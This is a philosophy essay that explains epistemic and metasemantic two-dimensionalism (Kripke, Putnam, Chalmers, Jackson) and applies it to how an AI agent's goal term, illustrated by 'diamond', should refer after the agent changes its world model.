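# Epistemic and Metasemantic Two-Dimensionalism as Accounts of AI Goal Terms

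## Goal terms, reference and two ways of evaluating a possibility

Two-dimensionalism is a family of theories in the philosophy of language on which what a word applies to depends on two things. The first is what the actual world is like, because people attach many words to things they find around them. The second is which possible situation a speaker is using the word to describe. Logicians and philosophers first developed the framework for words such as "I", "now" and "actually". David Chalmers and Frank Jackson later applied it to language in general, including names and words for natural kinds such as "water", and they hold that it captures part of what those words mean. Robert Stalnaker uses the same framework but denies that it describes meanings. Scott Soames denies that names and kind terms have a descriptive meaning of this sort. Their disagreement bears on any agent that has a goal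 term, which is a word or internal representation that specifies what the agent is to bring about or preserve.

Suppose engineers train an agent to produce "diamond". They give it no chemical definition, only samples labelled "diamond", all of them clear and hard, and the agent comes to identify diamond as the clear, hard crystal found here. That condition is the term's descriptive role, and whatever satisfies it in a given world is the role-filler. In one possible world, v1, the samples and the rest of the clear, hard crystal in the region are a carbon lattice, C. In another, v2, they are a different crystal, Z, which looks the same and scratches glass just as well. (Real diamond is carbon, but the agent has only the samples to go on.) The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it analyses the samples in a laboratory. Once it knows what they consist of, should its word "diamond" still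 apply to whatever plays the role? If so, is that because of the word's meaning or because of something else, such as what the engineers wanted?

In de Blanc's (2011) *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an agent undergoes an ontological crisis when its goal refers to the states or objects of one model of the world and it then adopts a new model in which that goal may no longer be well-defined. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature through the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may contain no reference to atoms. The diamond case is milder because the agent's new model still contains clear, hard crystals, and the open question is which of them the word "diamond" covers.

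### Extension, intension and rigid designation

The extension of an expression is whatever it applies to. The extension of a name is its bearer, that of "chess player" is the class of chess players, and that of a sentence is its truth value. A stock example in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) shows that there is more to meaning than extension. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but differ in meaning. Putnam also warned that treating an extension as a set with a sharp boundary is a severe idealization. "Tree" has borderline cases, and "diamond" would too, so an example with just two crystals assumes there are no such cases.

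Philosophers who work with possible worlds capture what extension leaves out by giving each expression an intension, a function from each possible world to the expression's extension there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates this with the name "Roger Federer" and descriptions of the best tennis player in history and the best-known Swiss person in 2020. The example assumes that all three pick out the same man. Had history gone slightly differently, the descriptions would have picked out other people, but speakers still refer to him when they use the name to describe that history. The name and the descriptions therefore have different intensions.

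In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible world in which that thing exists. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the President of the U.S. in 1970" is not, because Humphrey might have been President that year. For Kripke, a possible world is a situation that speakers stipulate, and they are free to stipulate that it involves Nixon himself. They therefore don't need a way of recognising him in that world before they can say anything about him there, and it doesn't matter what the people in that situation would have called him.

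Kripke argued that words for natural kinds behave like names in this respect. In an example he admitted was somewhat artificial, he imagined a person who introduces the word "gold" as the name of the substance found in the items over there, or at least in almost all of them. From then on, the word applies to that substance in every world. The items fix the word's reference without supplying a synonym for it, since gold could have existed without them. The "almost all" allows for a few pieces of fool's gold among the items. If they turn out to be more thoroughly mixed, speakers may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they may drop the word. The engineers' labelled crystals correspond to Kripke's items, and a real training set would also include some crystals wrongly labelled as diamonds.

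### The necessary a posteriori

A truth is a priori if someone can know it independently of experience, and a posteriori if knowing it requires experience. It is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could. Few philosophers before Kripke kept these two distinctions apart. He illustrated the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is presumably necessarily true if it is true, and necessarily false if it is false, but it does not follow that anyone knows a priori whether it is true.

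"Water is H2O" is Kripke's best-known example of a truth that is both necessary and a posteriori. It is a posteriori because chemists had to discover it. If it is true and both "water" and "H2O" are rigid, then each term picks out the same substance in every world where that substance exists. Since the two terms pick out one substance in the actual world, there is no world in which they pick out different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* states the general principle that a true identity between two rigid designators is necessary, even when nobody can know it a priori. A liquid that looked, felt and tasted like water but had a different structure would therefore be "fool's water" rather than water.

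An obvious objection is that, before the chemistry was known, water might have turned out to be something else, and whatever might have turned out to be so might have been so. Kripke accepted the inference from "might have turned out" to "might have been", but denied that, strictly speaking, water might have turned out otherwise. His example is a wooden table that could not have been made of ice, although people say it might have turned out to be. Someone could, however, have had exactly the same sensory evidence in front of a different table, made of ice, in the same place in the room. Two-dimensional semantics has separate dimensions for what could have been true of this table and what a person with this evidence could have been facing.

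### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, reached much the same view of kind terms through a thought experiment. Twin Earth is very like Earth, and some of its people speak English, but the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. In 1750, before the relevant chemistry existed on either planet, an Earthling and his Twin Earth counterpart could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam held that the Earthling's word "water" still applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, so a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine a word's extension.

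Putnam then turned the two planets into two possible worlds. In each world he points to a glass and says that this is water. The glass holds H2O in W1, the actual world, and XYZ in W2. There are two theories of what his pointing achieves. On the first, a liquid in any world counts as water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass in that world, so water is H2O in W1 and XYZ in W2. On the second, a liquid in any world counts as water only if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass in the actual world. Putnam chose the second theory, which makes "water" rigid, and concluded that the word has a different meaning in W2.

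Putnam admitted that this last step was a choice. One could instead say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but a different extension on each, as everybody says about "I" when two speakers use it. This would mean giving up the old principle that meaning determines extension. He explained in a footnote why he rejected this option. Suppose that the word on Twin Earth changes its sound to "quaxel". A change of sound does not change meaning, so "water" and "quaxel" would mean the same while applying to different liquids, which he found highly counterintuitive. The example may not persuade someone who already thinks that "water" works like "I", since an English speaker's "I" and a French speaker's "je" mean roughly the same but refer to different people.

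### The matrix for "diamond"

The agent can take v2 in two ways. It can treat v2 as a hypothesis about how things really are: suppose that the crystals on the bench are in fact Z. Then it considers v2 as actual. Or it can hold the real world fixed, say as v1, and ask how things would have been if the local crystal had been Z. Then it considers v2 as counterfactual. A two-dimensional matrix has the worlds considered as actual in its rows and the same worlds considered as counterfactual in its columns. If "diamond" is rigid and the samples fix its reference, the matrix looks like this:

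| Rigid "diamond" | v1 as counterfactual | v2 as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| v1 as actual | C | C |
| v2 as actual | Z | Z |

For comparison, here is the matrix of the description "the clear, hard crystal common here", where "here" refers to the same region in both worlds:

| The description | v1 as counterfactual | v2 as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| v1 as actual | C | Z |
| v2 as actual | C | Z |

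The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, consists of the cells in which the same world is considered both as actual and as counterfactual. It reads C, Z in both tables, and the two diagonals would match in any example of this kind. To see why, let R(w) be the role-filler in world w, so that R(v1) = C and R(v2) = Z, and let a be the world considered as actual and c the world considered as counterfactual. The rigid term has the extension R(a) in every cell of row a, and the description has the extension R(c) in every cell of column c. On the diagonal a and c are the same world, so the two extensions are the same. They differ only in cells where R(a) and R(c) are different substances.

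Suppose that the laboratory finds Z. The agent now knows that the second row is the actual one. If it keeps to the role, it will apply "diamond" to the clear, hard crystal common in the region, which is Z. If it keeps to the referent, it will apply the word to the substance it referred to all along, which is also Z, since the samples were Z before anyone tested them. The two policies must give the same result for the actual world, however many worlds the matrix contains, because the actual row and the diagonal cross in that cell. If the agent used to believe that diamond was carbon, it has to give up that belief, but it doesn't have to choose between role and referent. Kripke made a similar point about science: discoveries about what a kind essentially is do not change the meaning of its name, because the possibility of such discoveries was part of the enterprise from the start.

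The policies differ off the diagonal. Suppose v1 is actual, and we are evaluating a situation in which Z had been the common clear, hard crystal. The rigid term applies to C in that situation, however rare C is there, while the description applies to Z. An agent that compares possible outcomes before it acts has to answer questions roughly like this, so much of what it produces could depend on which matrix its goal term has.

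The agreement at the actual world depends on the example's setup, in which the samples in both worlds really are clear and hard, and really are the common crystal of the region. Kripke imagined an optical illusion, widespread in the gold-mining countries, that made blue gold look yellow. He thought the newspapers would then report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. If the engineers' samples likewise turned out to be cloudy, "the same stuff as the samples" and "the clear, hard crystal found here" could refer to different substances at the actual world, and the agent would need to know which description had fixed the reference. The role would also no longer determine what "diamond" referred to if the engineers had defined the word by chemical structure. Every cell would then contain C, and an agent in v2 would learn that its samples had never been diamond.

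Sentences have matrices as well, with truth values in the cells. Here are two for the rigid "diamond", with the entries for v1 and v2 as counterfactual side by side:

| | "Diamond is a carbon lattice" | "Diamond is the clear, hard crystal common here" |
|---|---|---|
| v1 as actual | T, T | T, F |
| v2 as actual | F, F | F, T |

The sentence about carbon is true throughout the first row, so if v1 is actual, the sentence is necessary with respect to these two worlds. Its diagonal is T, F, so the agent cannot know it without a test. "Water is H2O" has the same pattern. The sentence about the common crystal is true whichever world is actual, so its diagonal is T, T, but each row contains an F because some other crystal might have been the common one. Kripke accepted such contingent a priori truths where a speaker fixes a reference by stipulation, as with the statement that one metre is the length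 of a certain bar in Paris.

The least disputed use of such a matrix is David Kaplan's theory of words like "I". Kaplan distinguished the content of an expression, which determines its extension at each possible world, from its character, a rule that takes each context of use to a content. He took contents to be structures built from individuals and properties, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains, so a row of a matrix only represents a content. When Barack Obama says "I" in his inaugural address, the row for that context has Obama in every cell. If the context is instead a world where John McCain won and gave the address, the row has McCain in every cell. The whole matrix represents the character, a rule that competent English speakers know even when they don't know who is talking. On Kaplan's theory, a proper name has the same content in every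 context, so the matrix for "Barack Obama" has Obama in every cell of every row. The rigid "diamond" in the first table has the same pattern as "I".

### Semantic and metasemantic facts

Someone can accept every entry in these tables and still deny that they have anything to do with what "diamond" means. A semantic fact is a fact about what a term means, or one that follows from its meaning. A metasemantic fact is a fact that makes the term mean what it does, such as a fact about its causal history or how people use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* describes a metasemantic theory as an attempt to explain what it is about a person or group that gives their symbols the meanings they have. David Lewis drew much the same distinction in 1970, and the encyclopedia quotes his warning that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics."

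In v1, it is a semantic fact that the agent's word "diamond" applies to C. It is a metasemantic fact that the engineers put the label on these crystals and not on the quartz on the next shelf. The descriptive role, "the clear, hard crystal found here", is harder to classify. It may be part of what the word means, in which case an agent that failed to grasp it would not understand the word. Or it may be part of the history of how the word came to mean C, in which case an agent could understand the word without knowing that history, much as people use a surname without knowing how the family got it.

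The matrix is compatible with both answers. The framework is "just a formal tool", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and a theory of meaning based on it must specify what the two sets of worlds represent, how to fill in the cells, and what the entries explain. Jackson, Chalmers and Stalnaker disagree mainly about the rows, rather than the columns. Jackson takes the rows to be ways the speakers' surroundings might actually be, and the diagonal to follow a rule that the speakers share. Chalmers takes them to be hypotheses about the actual world that a priori reasoning cannot rule out. He calls the function from these hypotheses to extensions the primary intension, and counts it as an aspect of meaning. Stalnaker takes the rows to be circumstances in which the word might have had another meaning, and his propositional concepts record which proposition a sentence would have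 expressed in each.

So when v1 is actual, the "Z, Z" in the second row has two different readings. Chalmers and Jackson take it to reflect something about the meaning "diamond" already has in v1, while Stalnaker takes it to give the meaning the word would have had if the samples had been Z. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics*, some defenders of the first reading question whether there is any principled line between semantic and metasemantic theories, and suspect that the dispute may be merely verbal. Even if they are right, an agent in v1 would still have to decide whether a world full of Z is a world full of diamond.

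## Chalmers on the primary intension as part of meaning

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus, the first given to a bright object in the evening sky and the second to one in the morning sky. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, whereas "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial. Gottlob Frege concluded that the two names differ in an aspect of meaning, which he called sense, even though they refer to the same object. Rudolf Carnap later tried to explain sense in terms of intensions. If Kripke is right about names, both names are rigid and so have the same intension, which means intensions can't explain how their senses differ.

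Chalmers (2004) wants to recover Frege's idea without giving up Kripke's. He points out that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" can refer to different things when we consider worlds as actual. If the object in the evening sky turns out to be a satellite of the earth, then Hesperus is a satellite, while Phosphorus may still be Venus. Similarly, an agent that hasn't analysed its samples can wonder whether diamond is a carbon lattice without making any mistake in reasoning. Chalmers accounts for this by giving each expression two intensions. The secondary intension, which Kripke's arguments concern, covers worlds considered as counterfactual. The primary intension, which Chalmers also calls the epistemic intension, covers worlds considered as actual.

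### Scenarios and the definition

A claim is epistemically possible, in Chalmers' sense, if a priori reasoning cannot rule it out. This is more permissive than the everyday notion because the claim that water is XYZ counts as possible, even though chemists know it is false. It is also stricter, because a false arithmetical claim counts as impossible even if nobody has spotted the error. A scenario is an epistemic possibility that is as specific as it can be. Someone who knew which scenario was actual could work out every other truth by reasoning alone.

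Let W be a scenario, D a complete description of W, and S a sentence. The primary intension of S is true at W if and only if a priori reasoning can rule out "D and not S", or equivalently, the conditional "if D, then S" is a priori. Chalmers then says that W verifies S. The primary intension is false at W if a priori reasoning can rule out "D and S", and indeterminate if it can rule out neither conjunction.

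If the description of v2 included the sentence "diamond is Z", the definition would only return what the description had already stipulated. When Chalmers treats scenarios as possible worlds, he therefore limits D to what he calls semantically neutral words, plus "I" and "now". A word is neutral if its application to counterfactual worlds doesn't depend on how the actual world turns out. "Philosopher" and "cause" are plausible examples, whereas "water" and "Hesperus" are not neutral. He admits that defining neutrality in precise formal terms is still an open problem.

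The terms "I" and "now" are included because a complete objective description can leave out where the thinker is. Suppose the common clear, hard crystal is C in a world's northern region and Z in its southern region. An agent could know all this and still not know which crystal is "found here". So Chalmers usually takes a scenario to be a centred world, which is a possible world with a marked individual and time. Centring this world on someone in the north gives a different scenario from centring it on someone in the south.

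If the agent identifies diamond by the descriptive role, the primary intension of "Diamond is a carbon lattice" is true at v1 and false at v2. The description D1 gives the look, hardness, composition and distribution of the things around the agent without using the word "diamond". It includes the fact that the clear, hard crystal there is the carbon lattice C, so the agent cannot coherently accept D1 and deny that diamond is a carbon lattice. D2 is the same except that the crystal is Z, so the agent cannot coherently accept D2 and hold that diamond is a carbon lattice. The primary intension of the word "diamond" has the value C at v1 and Z at v2, because D1 implies that diamond is C and D2 implies that it is Z.

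These are the values on the diagonal of the matrix for the rigid "diamond". Chalmers treats this as a consequence of his definition and objects to defining the primary intension as a diagonal. He compares the functions f(x) = x³ and g(x, y) = x³ + sin(x − y). When x and y are equal, the sine is zero, so g(x, x) is the same function as f(x), but this does not mean that cubing a number involves trigonometry. Similarly, an agent does not have to fill in the rest of the row to find out what "diamond" applies to if v2 is actual.

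All of this assumes that conditionals such as "if D2, then diamond is Z" are a priori. Chalmers calls the underlying idea scrutability. Given enough information in a fairly limited vocabulary, a speaker can work out whether a sentence is true without further empirical information. He argues that someone who knew the appearance, behaviour, composition and distribution of the stuff in their surroundings could infer that water is H2O, even after suspending all their other empirical beliefs. He and Jackson defended a version of this at length in a 2001 paper.

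Someone might object that the inference relies on empirical knowledge of how substances work, for example that stuff with the same microscopic structure tends to behave alike. Chalmers would answer by putting that information into D, where the agent can use it without already knowing it. For readers who distrust the notion of the a priori, he offers a fallback that defines the intension by what a thinker should rationally conclude on accepting D or, in a related version, by how confident the thinker should be in S given D. This fallback keeps the intension's role but ties it less firmly to meaning, since people often change which inferences they draw without changing what their words mean.

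### The Core Thesis

Chalmers wants the primary intension to provide a general link between meaning and reasoning. He calls this link the Core Thesis, on which a sentence S is a priori if and only if its primary intension is true at every scenario. In *Scott Soames' Two-Dimensionalism* (2006), a later reply to Soames, he describes it as the distinctive thesis of his kind of two-dimensionalism. Kaplan claimed something like it for words such as "I", but Chalmers claims it for every sentence that can be true or false.

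One direction is easy to show. If S is a priori, then a priori reasoning can rule out "not S". It can therefore also rule out "D and not S" for any description D, so S is true at every scenario.

For the other direction, suppose S is not a priori. Then "not S" is epistemically possible. Starting with "not S", we can add sentences, each compatible with everything before it, until no question remains open. The result is a complete description D that implies "not S". If every such description corresponds to a scenario, then S is false at some scenario. For example, if we start with the negation of "Diamond is a carbon lattice" and fill in the rest of the world, one possible result is v2.

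The second direction depends on there being enough scenarios. Chalmers mentions theists who believe that an omniscient being exists necessarily but that nobody can know this a priori. On their view, "No omniscient being exists" is epistemically possible but true in no possible world, so the Core Thesis fails if scenarios are centred possible worlds. Chalmers thinks such views are mistaken, but he also offers a construction that doesn't depend on refuting them. It replaces possible worlds with classes of equivalent complete descriptions in an idealised language, with infinitely long sentences if necessary. The Core Thesis then holds more or less by design. Chalmers concedes this, and says that the notion is valuable for what it helps to analyse.

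The thesis implies that two terms have the same primary intension just in case it is a priori that they apply to the same things. In the diamond case, if v1 is actual, "diamond" and "carbon lattice C" have the same secondary intension but different primary intensions, because the agent needs laboratory work to learn that they apply to the same things. "Diamond" and "the clear, hard crystal common here" have the same primary intension, given the role that the example assigns to "diamond", but different secondary intensions, because only "diamond" is rigid.

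### What a word would refer to and what it applies to

Chalmers spends much of his paper arguing against an easier way to read the rows of a matrix. On this reading, each row stands for a context in which somebody uses the word, and the entry is what the word refers to in that context. Chalmers calls a function of this kind a contextual intension. For v1 and v2, it gives the same results as an epistemic intension, so the two are easy to confuse.

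Two more worlds distinguish them. In v3 the clear, hard crystal around the agent is C, but everybody uses "diamond" for steel. (Chalmers has a similar example, Steel Earth, in which "water" refers to steel.) In v4 the crystal is Z and nobody has ever spoken or written anything.

| World | What "diamond" refers to when people there use it | What the agent's own word applies to if that world is actual |
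|---|---|---|
| v1 | C | C |
| v2 | Z | Z |
| v3 | steel | C |
| v4 | no use to evaluate | Z |

The middle column cannot satisfy the Core Thesis, because any string of letters could have meant anything. In some worlds, people use the words "bachelors are unmarried" to mean that horses are cows, so even that sentence has a false entry in the column.

A natural repair is to count only uses of the same word in the same language. That removes v3, but it may also remove v2. Many philosophers hold that a kind term has its referent essentially, so a word for XYZ would not be our word "water". On that view, "Water is H2O" is true in every context where it has a value, although it is a posteriori. One could instead count uses that share the speaker's descriptive meaning, which would include Twin Earth and exclude Steel Earth. But sorting uses this way assumes that words have such a descriptive meaning,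 which is the disputed claim the theory is meant to establish.

Even if someone solved the sorting problem, the sentence "Language exists", where "language" means actual speech or writing, would still be a counterexample to the Core Thesis for contextual intensions. Anyone who utters this sentence with its present meaning utters a truth, because the utterance is itself language. Its contextual intension is therefore true wherever it has a value. But the sentence is a posteriori, since people know from experience that language exists, and a priori reasoning cannot rule out a world without it.

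A defender of contextual intensions might extend them to silent worlds by asking what would be true if somebody uttered "Language exists" there. But the utterance would bring language into the world, so the sentence would be true again. The epistemic definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to use the sentence in the scenario. The description of v4 includes the fact that nobody speaks or writes. A thinker can tell by reasoning alone that this contradicts "Language exists", so the primary intension of the sentence is false at v4.

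The case could matter in practice for an agent whose goal was to preserve human language. If the agent had lost contact with everyone, it would need to take seriously the hypothesis that language had died out, and the fact that the sentence is true whenever anybody says it would not help. More generally, the epistemic reading makes the descriptive role a property of the word the agent has now. What the agent or its makers would have meant by the same letters in other circumstances is a separate matter, and v3 shows how much the two can differ.

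### Whose word it is

Chalmers assigns primary intensions to tokens, which are particular uses of a word by particular thinkers. His main example is "Neptune". The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced the name, roughly, for whatever was perturbing the orbit of Uranus, so it was a priori for him that Neptune, if it exists, perturbs its orbit. Chalmers imagines that Le Verrier's wife picked up the name from her husband without hearing about Uranus. She uses it for whatever he calls "Neptune", and she could not learn by reflection alone how the planet affects other planets.

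If the actual world is one where an asteroid perturbs Uranus and nobody has ever used the name "Neptune", then "Neptune is an asteroid" is true as Le Verrier uses it, but not as his wife does. Their tokens of the name have the same referent but different primary intensions. Chalmers thinks such differences are common for names and natural kind terms, and less common for words like "I", "today" and perhaps "circle". Jackson instead thinks speakers share the role by convention.

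Engineers and their agent could therefore use "diamond" with different primary intensions. Suppose the engineers mean a substance with the structure of C, whatever it looks like, while the agent means the clear, hard crystal found here. If v1 is actual, the two will agree about every sample on the bench. They disagree only about v2, where the crystal on the bench is diamond in the agent's usage but not in the engineers'. Correctly labelled carbon samples would not reveal this difference, however many there were.

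The agent might also defer to the engineers, as Le Verrier's wife defers to her husband, and use "diamond" for whatever they call "diamond". The last column of the table would then need correcting, because a deferring agent's word applies to steel if v3 is actual. Chalmers accepts this result for people who use "water" wholly deferentially. Determining what an agent's goal term applies to in a given scenario therefore requires knowing whether the agent goes by the look of the crystals or by what its makers say, and training on labelled samples is compatible with either.

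### Ideal reasoning

The definition also idealises the agent's reasoning. Chalmers calls a thought a priori if ideal reflection could conclusively justify it without relying on experience. A theorem counts even if its proof is too long for any human to follow. Generalising from examples does not justify a thought conclusively, since a well-supported generalisation can be false. If it is a priori for the agent that diamonds are clear, this is because of how the agent uses the word "diamond", not because it has seen a thousand clear diamonds.

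Someone who accepts the hypothesis that they have just taken a drug that damages their ability to add should arguably suspend judgement on whether 57 + 46 = 103. If the primary intension depended on what a thinker ought to conclude after accepting a hypothesis, the equation would be indeterminate at the drug scenario. On Chalmers' definition, the equation is true at every scenario, including this one.

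A thinker can therefore have a term whose primary intension they cannot work out. If Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, then "an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes" applies to nothing in any scenario, including those that an agent searching for such a number regards as open. When the agent finds the proof, it works out something about the meaning its goal term already had, without changing that meaning or discovering a new fact about its surroundings. Similarly, an agent that reads a complete description of v2 and wrongly concludes that diamond is carbon has made a mistake, and the primary intension of its term is unchanged.

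### What counts as a change of meaning

Suppose that the agent's word "diamond" has the descriptive role as its primary intension, and the laboratory finds Z. For this agent, "if D2, then diamond is Z" is a priori. Under Chalmers' definitions, an agent that accepts D2 and still denies that diamond is Z must either have made an error that better reasoning would correct, or be using the word with a different primary intension and therefore a different meaning.

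This is a strong answer to whether the term should follow the role, but it applies only to hypotheses about how things actually are. The agent uses the secondary intension for counterfactual situations, so Chalmers' view does not imply that an agent in v1 could satisfy its goal by replacing all the local carbon with a lookalike.

Chalmers also holds a position he calls semantic pluralism. An expression has many semantic values, including its extension and its two intensions, and he does not claim that any one of them is the meaning. He thinks disputes over which one is the meaning are largely terminological, and cares instead about whether a function with the stated properties exists and what it helps to explain. He insists that the primary intension is semantic rather than metasemantic. But because it can vary between speakers, it is usually not part of what a name or kind term means in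 English.

Pluralism makes a difference when an agent revises a role that has served it well. Suppose v1 is actual, the laboratory finds carbon, and the agent decides that "diamond" will now mean anything with that structure. The agent still applies the word to C, and the word's secondary intension is unchanged. Its primary intension has changed, because at v2 the old word applied to Z and the new one applies to C. For Chalmers, the agent has changed one aspect of the word's meaning and kept others, and there is no further fact about whether the meaning "really" changed. This seems right about the word, but it is less useful to the engineers, who wanted to know whether to worry. They can only find out by asking which aspect they were relying on.

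### Byrne and Pryor's objection

The role in the diamond case is short because the example stipulates it. The roles of ordinary words are harder to state. A common gloss on the role of "water" is "the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes", but sea water isn't drinkable. For "welfare", it is hard to know how to begin describing the role.

Alex Byrne and James Pryor, in *Bad Intensions*, argue that the problem is deeper than a lack of good definitions. They take two-dimensionalism to require that anyone who uses a name or kind term has a priori identifying knowledge of its referent, meaning that the user can know of some property, by reflection alone, that only the referent has it. Ordinary users do not seem to have such knowledge. Kripke observed that many people can use the name "Feynman" although all they could say about him is that he was a physicist, which is true of many people.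 If users had an identifying property in mind, somebody would probably have stated it by now.

Chalmers replies that his account requires only the conditionals, not identifying knowledge, which he doubts people have. The person who knows next to nothing about Feynman could still work out who he was, without having a description ready beforehand, if they learnt enough about the history of the name and the people who passed it on. The short descriptions that philosophers give, including Chalmers's own, are usually approximations.

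In the reply to Soames, Chalmers supports this with an analogy. Philosophers have tried for decades to define "knows" in other terms, and every definition has met a counterexample. Even if no definition ever succeeds, "knows" still has an intension, because each counterexample consists of a possible case and a judgement about whether the person in it knows. A function that assigns the right verdict to each case will agree with all these judgements, however irregular the pattern.

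Chalmers treats names the same way. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the incompleteness theorem and that Gödel had taken the credit. Most people judge that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, which counts against analyzing the name as "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Chalmers adds a case in which Wittgenstein turns out to have led a double life, calling himself Gödel and publishing the proofs. He thinks we would then say that Gödel was Wittgenstein, but that we would not if the details were slightly different. A description has to be revised for each new case like this, whereas the primary intension is a function whose values already include these verdicts.

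This answers the demand for a definition. It also makes the theory very hard to refute with examples, which is one of Soames' complaints. Chalmers accepts that examples alone cannot refute it, and says that the argument should be about scrutability instead. Speaks, in *Epistemic Two-Dimensionalism and the Epistemic Argument*, agrees that two-dimensionalism need not be a theory about descriptions, and that it therefore avoids Kripke's original charge of classifying a posteriori claims as a priori. But he argues that the most promising versions face a closely related charge. This is to be expected, because Chalmers still needs a priori conditionals even without definitions, and a function that merely fits our judgements about cases is no evidence that we could have made those judgements a priori.

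Even if the reply succeeds, writing the role down is hard. If scenarios differed in only twenty yes-or-no respects, there would be 2²⁰ of them, a little over a million, and a complete table for one word would need an entry for each. Real scenarios differ in vastly more respects, so a designer has to write something shorter and hope that it agrees with the function. "The clear, hard crystal found here" works well for v1 and v2. To find out whether it also works for a scenario in which the local crystals are clear only because of a surface coating, the designer has to think of that scenario and judge it. There may be no finite description that gets every case right, and Chalmers' reply relies on his theory being compatible with that.

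Instead of writing the role down, the designer could describe a scenario to people without using the word "diamond", ask what in it they would call diamond, and train the agent on their answers. This is close to how Chalmers thinks we find out about primary intensions. But the people answering are not ideal reasoners, and none of them could take in a complete description of a world. They may also have different primary intensions for the word, in which case a compromise between their answers could fail to match how any of them uses it.

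On Chalmers' account, if the trained agent and its teachers disagree about a new scenario, the agent has either reasoned badly or come to use the word with a different meaning. The remedy presumably depends on which. To find out, the designer would need to know what the agent would conclude after ideal reflection on its own use of the word, and the agent's answers so far are not enough to establish this.

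## Jackson on the A-intension as a shared convention

Frank Jackson starts from how people communicate, whereas Chalmers starts from what a single thinker could work out by reasoning. When an engineer tells the agent that there is diamond in the north shaft, the agent can go and find it, even if neither of them knows what diamond consists of. Jackson thinks this works because both associate roughly the same descriptive role with the word, and know that they do.

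Jackson developed the view in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), a defence of conceptual analysis. As Yablo explains in his review, *Red, Bitter, Best*, the book makes a general claim about philosophical method and tests that method on disputes about mind, colour and morality. Jackson devotes a separate paper, *Why We Need A-Intensions* (2004), to the argument from communication.

### A-intensions and C-intensions

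Jackson wants to capture what a sentence tells a hearer about how things are, which he calls its representational content. Learning when a train leaves rules out some possibilities, so Jackson takes this content to be a set of possible worlds. The set could be the sentence's C-intension or its A-intension. The C-intension is the set of worlds at which the sentence is true, with the actual world held fixed. The A-intension is the set of worlds w such that the sentence is true at w on the supposition that w is actual.

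Jackson chooses the A-intension because of sentences like "Actually, there are electrons". This sentence gives a hearer the same information as "There are electrons", and the two have the same A-intension. But their C-intensions differ, because "actually" makes the longer sentence's truth at any world depend on whether the actual world contains electrons. It does, so the longer sentence is true even at worlds without any. Jackson says that, in general, a sentence's two intensions differ if and only if it contains "actually" or an equivalent device, perhaps implicitly.

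On his view "water" has such a device built in, and so would "diamond", which would mean something like "the actual clear, hard crystal found here". Suppose that v1 contains no Z, that v2 contains no C, and that v1 is actual:

| | C-intension | A-intension |
|---|---|---|
| "There is diamond" | v1 | v1, v2 |
| "There is carbon lattice C" | v1 | v1 |

The sentences have the same C-intension, but a hearer learns different things from them, since otherwise the laboratory would have had nothing to discover. Some philosophers deny the corresponding claim about water. They hold that people were unknowingly informing each other about H2O long before the chemist Lavoisier. Jackson replies that these philosophers still have to explain what people were knowingly telling each other, which was the original problem.

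### The argument from communication

The table assumes that "diamond" has a reference-fixing role. Many philosophers think Kripke and Putnam showed that kind terms have no such role, and that their reference depends on something users need not know about, such as a causal link. Jackson's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. People use words to tell each other what the world is like, and they succeed often enough to coordinate what they do.
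2. A word can do this only if its users associate it with a property and know about the association.
3. Some of these associations survive when people discuss situations that they know do not obtain.
4. Knowing the surviving associations is part of understanding the language.
5. Kind terms such as "water" and "gold" are useful for passing on information in the same way as adjectives such as "square".
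6. So kind terms very probably have known associations of this sort too, and these belong to their meaning.

Jackson cites the seminar he was addressing as evidence of coordination. It would be an extraordinary accident for his audience to be in one room at one time unless they mostly agreed on which properties went with the words in their notices and emails.

Jackson argues that people can get information from a sign only if they know what it is associated with. His example is the old practice of flying a yellow flag on a ship with yellow fever aboard. The flag informed the harbourmaster because seafarers had agreed on what it meant. Similarly, the number of rings in a tree corresponds to its age, but nobody could use the rings to tell a tree's age until botanists had discovered the connection. Words are like flags, except that the agreements about their meaning are mostly implicit. English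 speakers could have used "square" for round things, but they know that they don't.

The third premise narrows down which associations matter. Everyone knows that no square object is a diamond bigger than the Ritz, but people can still discuss a square diamond of that size. When they do, "square" stays associated with the shape but no longer with not being an enormous diamond. Jackson calls the associations that survive resilient, and he calls the property resiliently associated with a word its representational property. This report calls that property the word's descriptive role.

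The step from "square" to "water" is the most open to dispute. Jackson says his general remarks about words and properties create only a presumption, and he still has to explain why it is so hard to say what the property is for "water".

### Verdicts on cases

Jackson's explanation is that speakers know the representational property implicitly. Logic students who have never seen the formal definition of a well-formed formula can tell that "(p v q" lacks a bracket, and bridge players can pick out the legal moves without being able to write down all the rules. Similarly, speakers can say what to call "water" in various imagined situations, and the representational property is whatever guides those judgments. Jackson therefore treats Kripke's and Putnam's thought experiments as evidence for his view, because readers would not have found them convincing without a shared pattern of judgments.

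Jackson thinks philosophers looked for the wrong sort of property in the Twin Earth case. Most philosophers would call H2O on Twin Earth water even if it were neither clear nor liquid there. But unlike XYZ, it would still be the kind that is clear, liquid and so on among the things we are acquainted with here on Earth. The phrase "found here" plays the same role in the diamond example.

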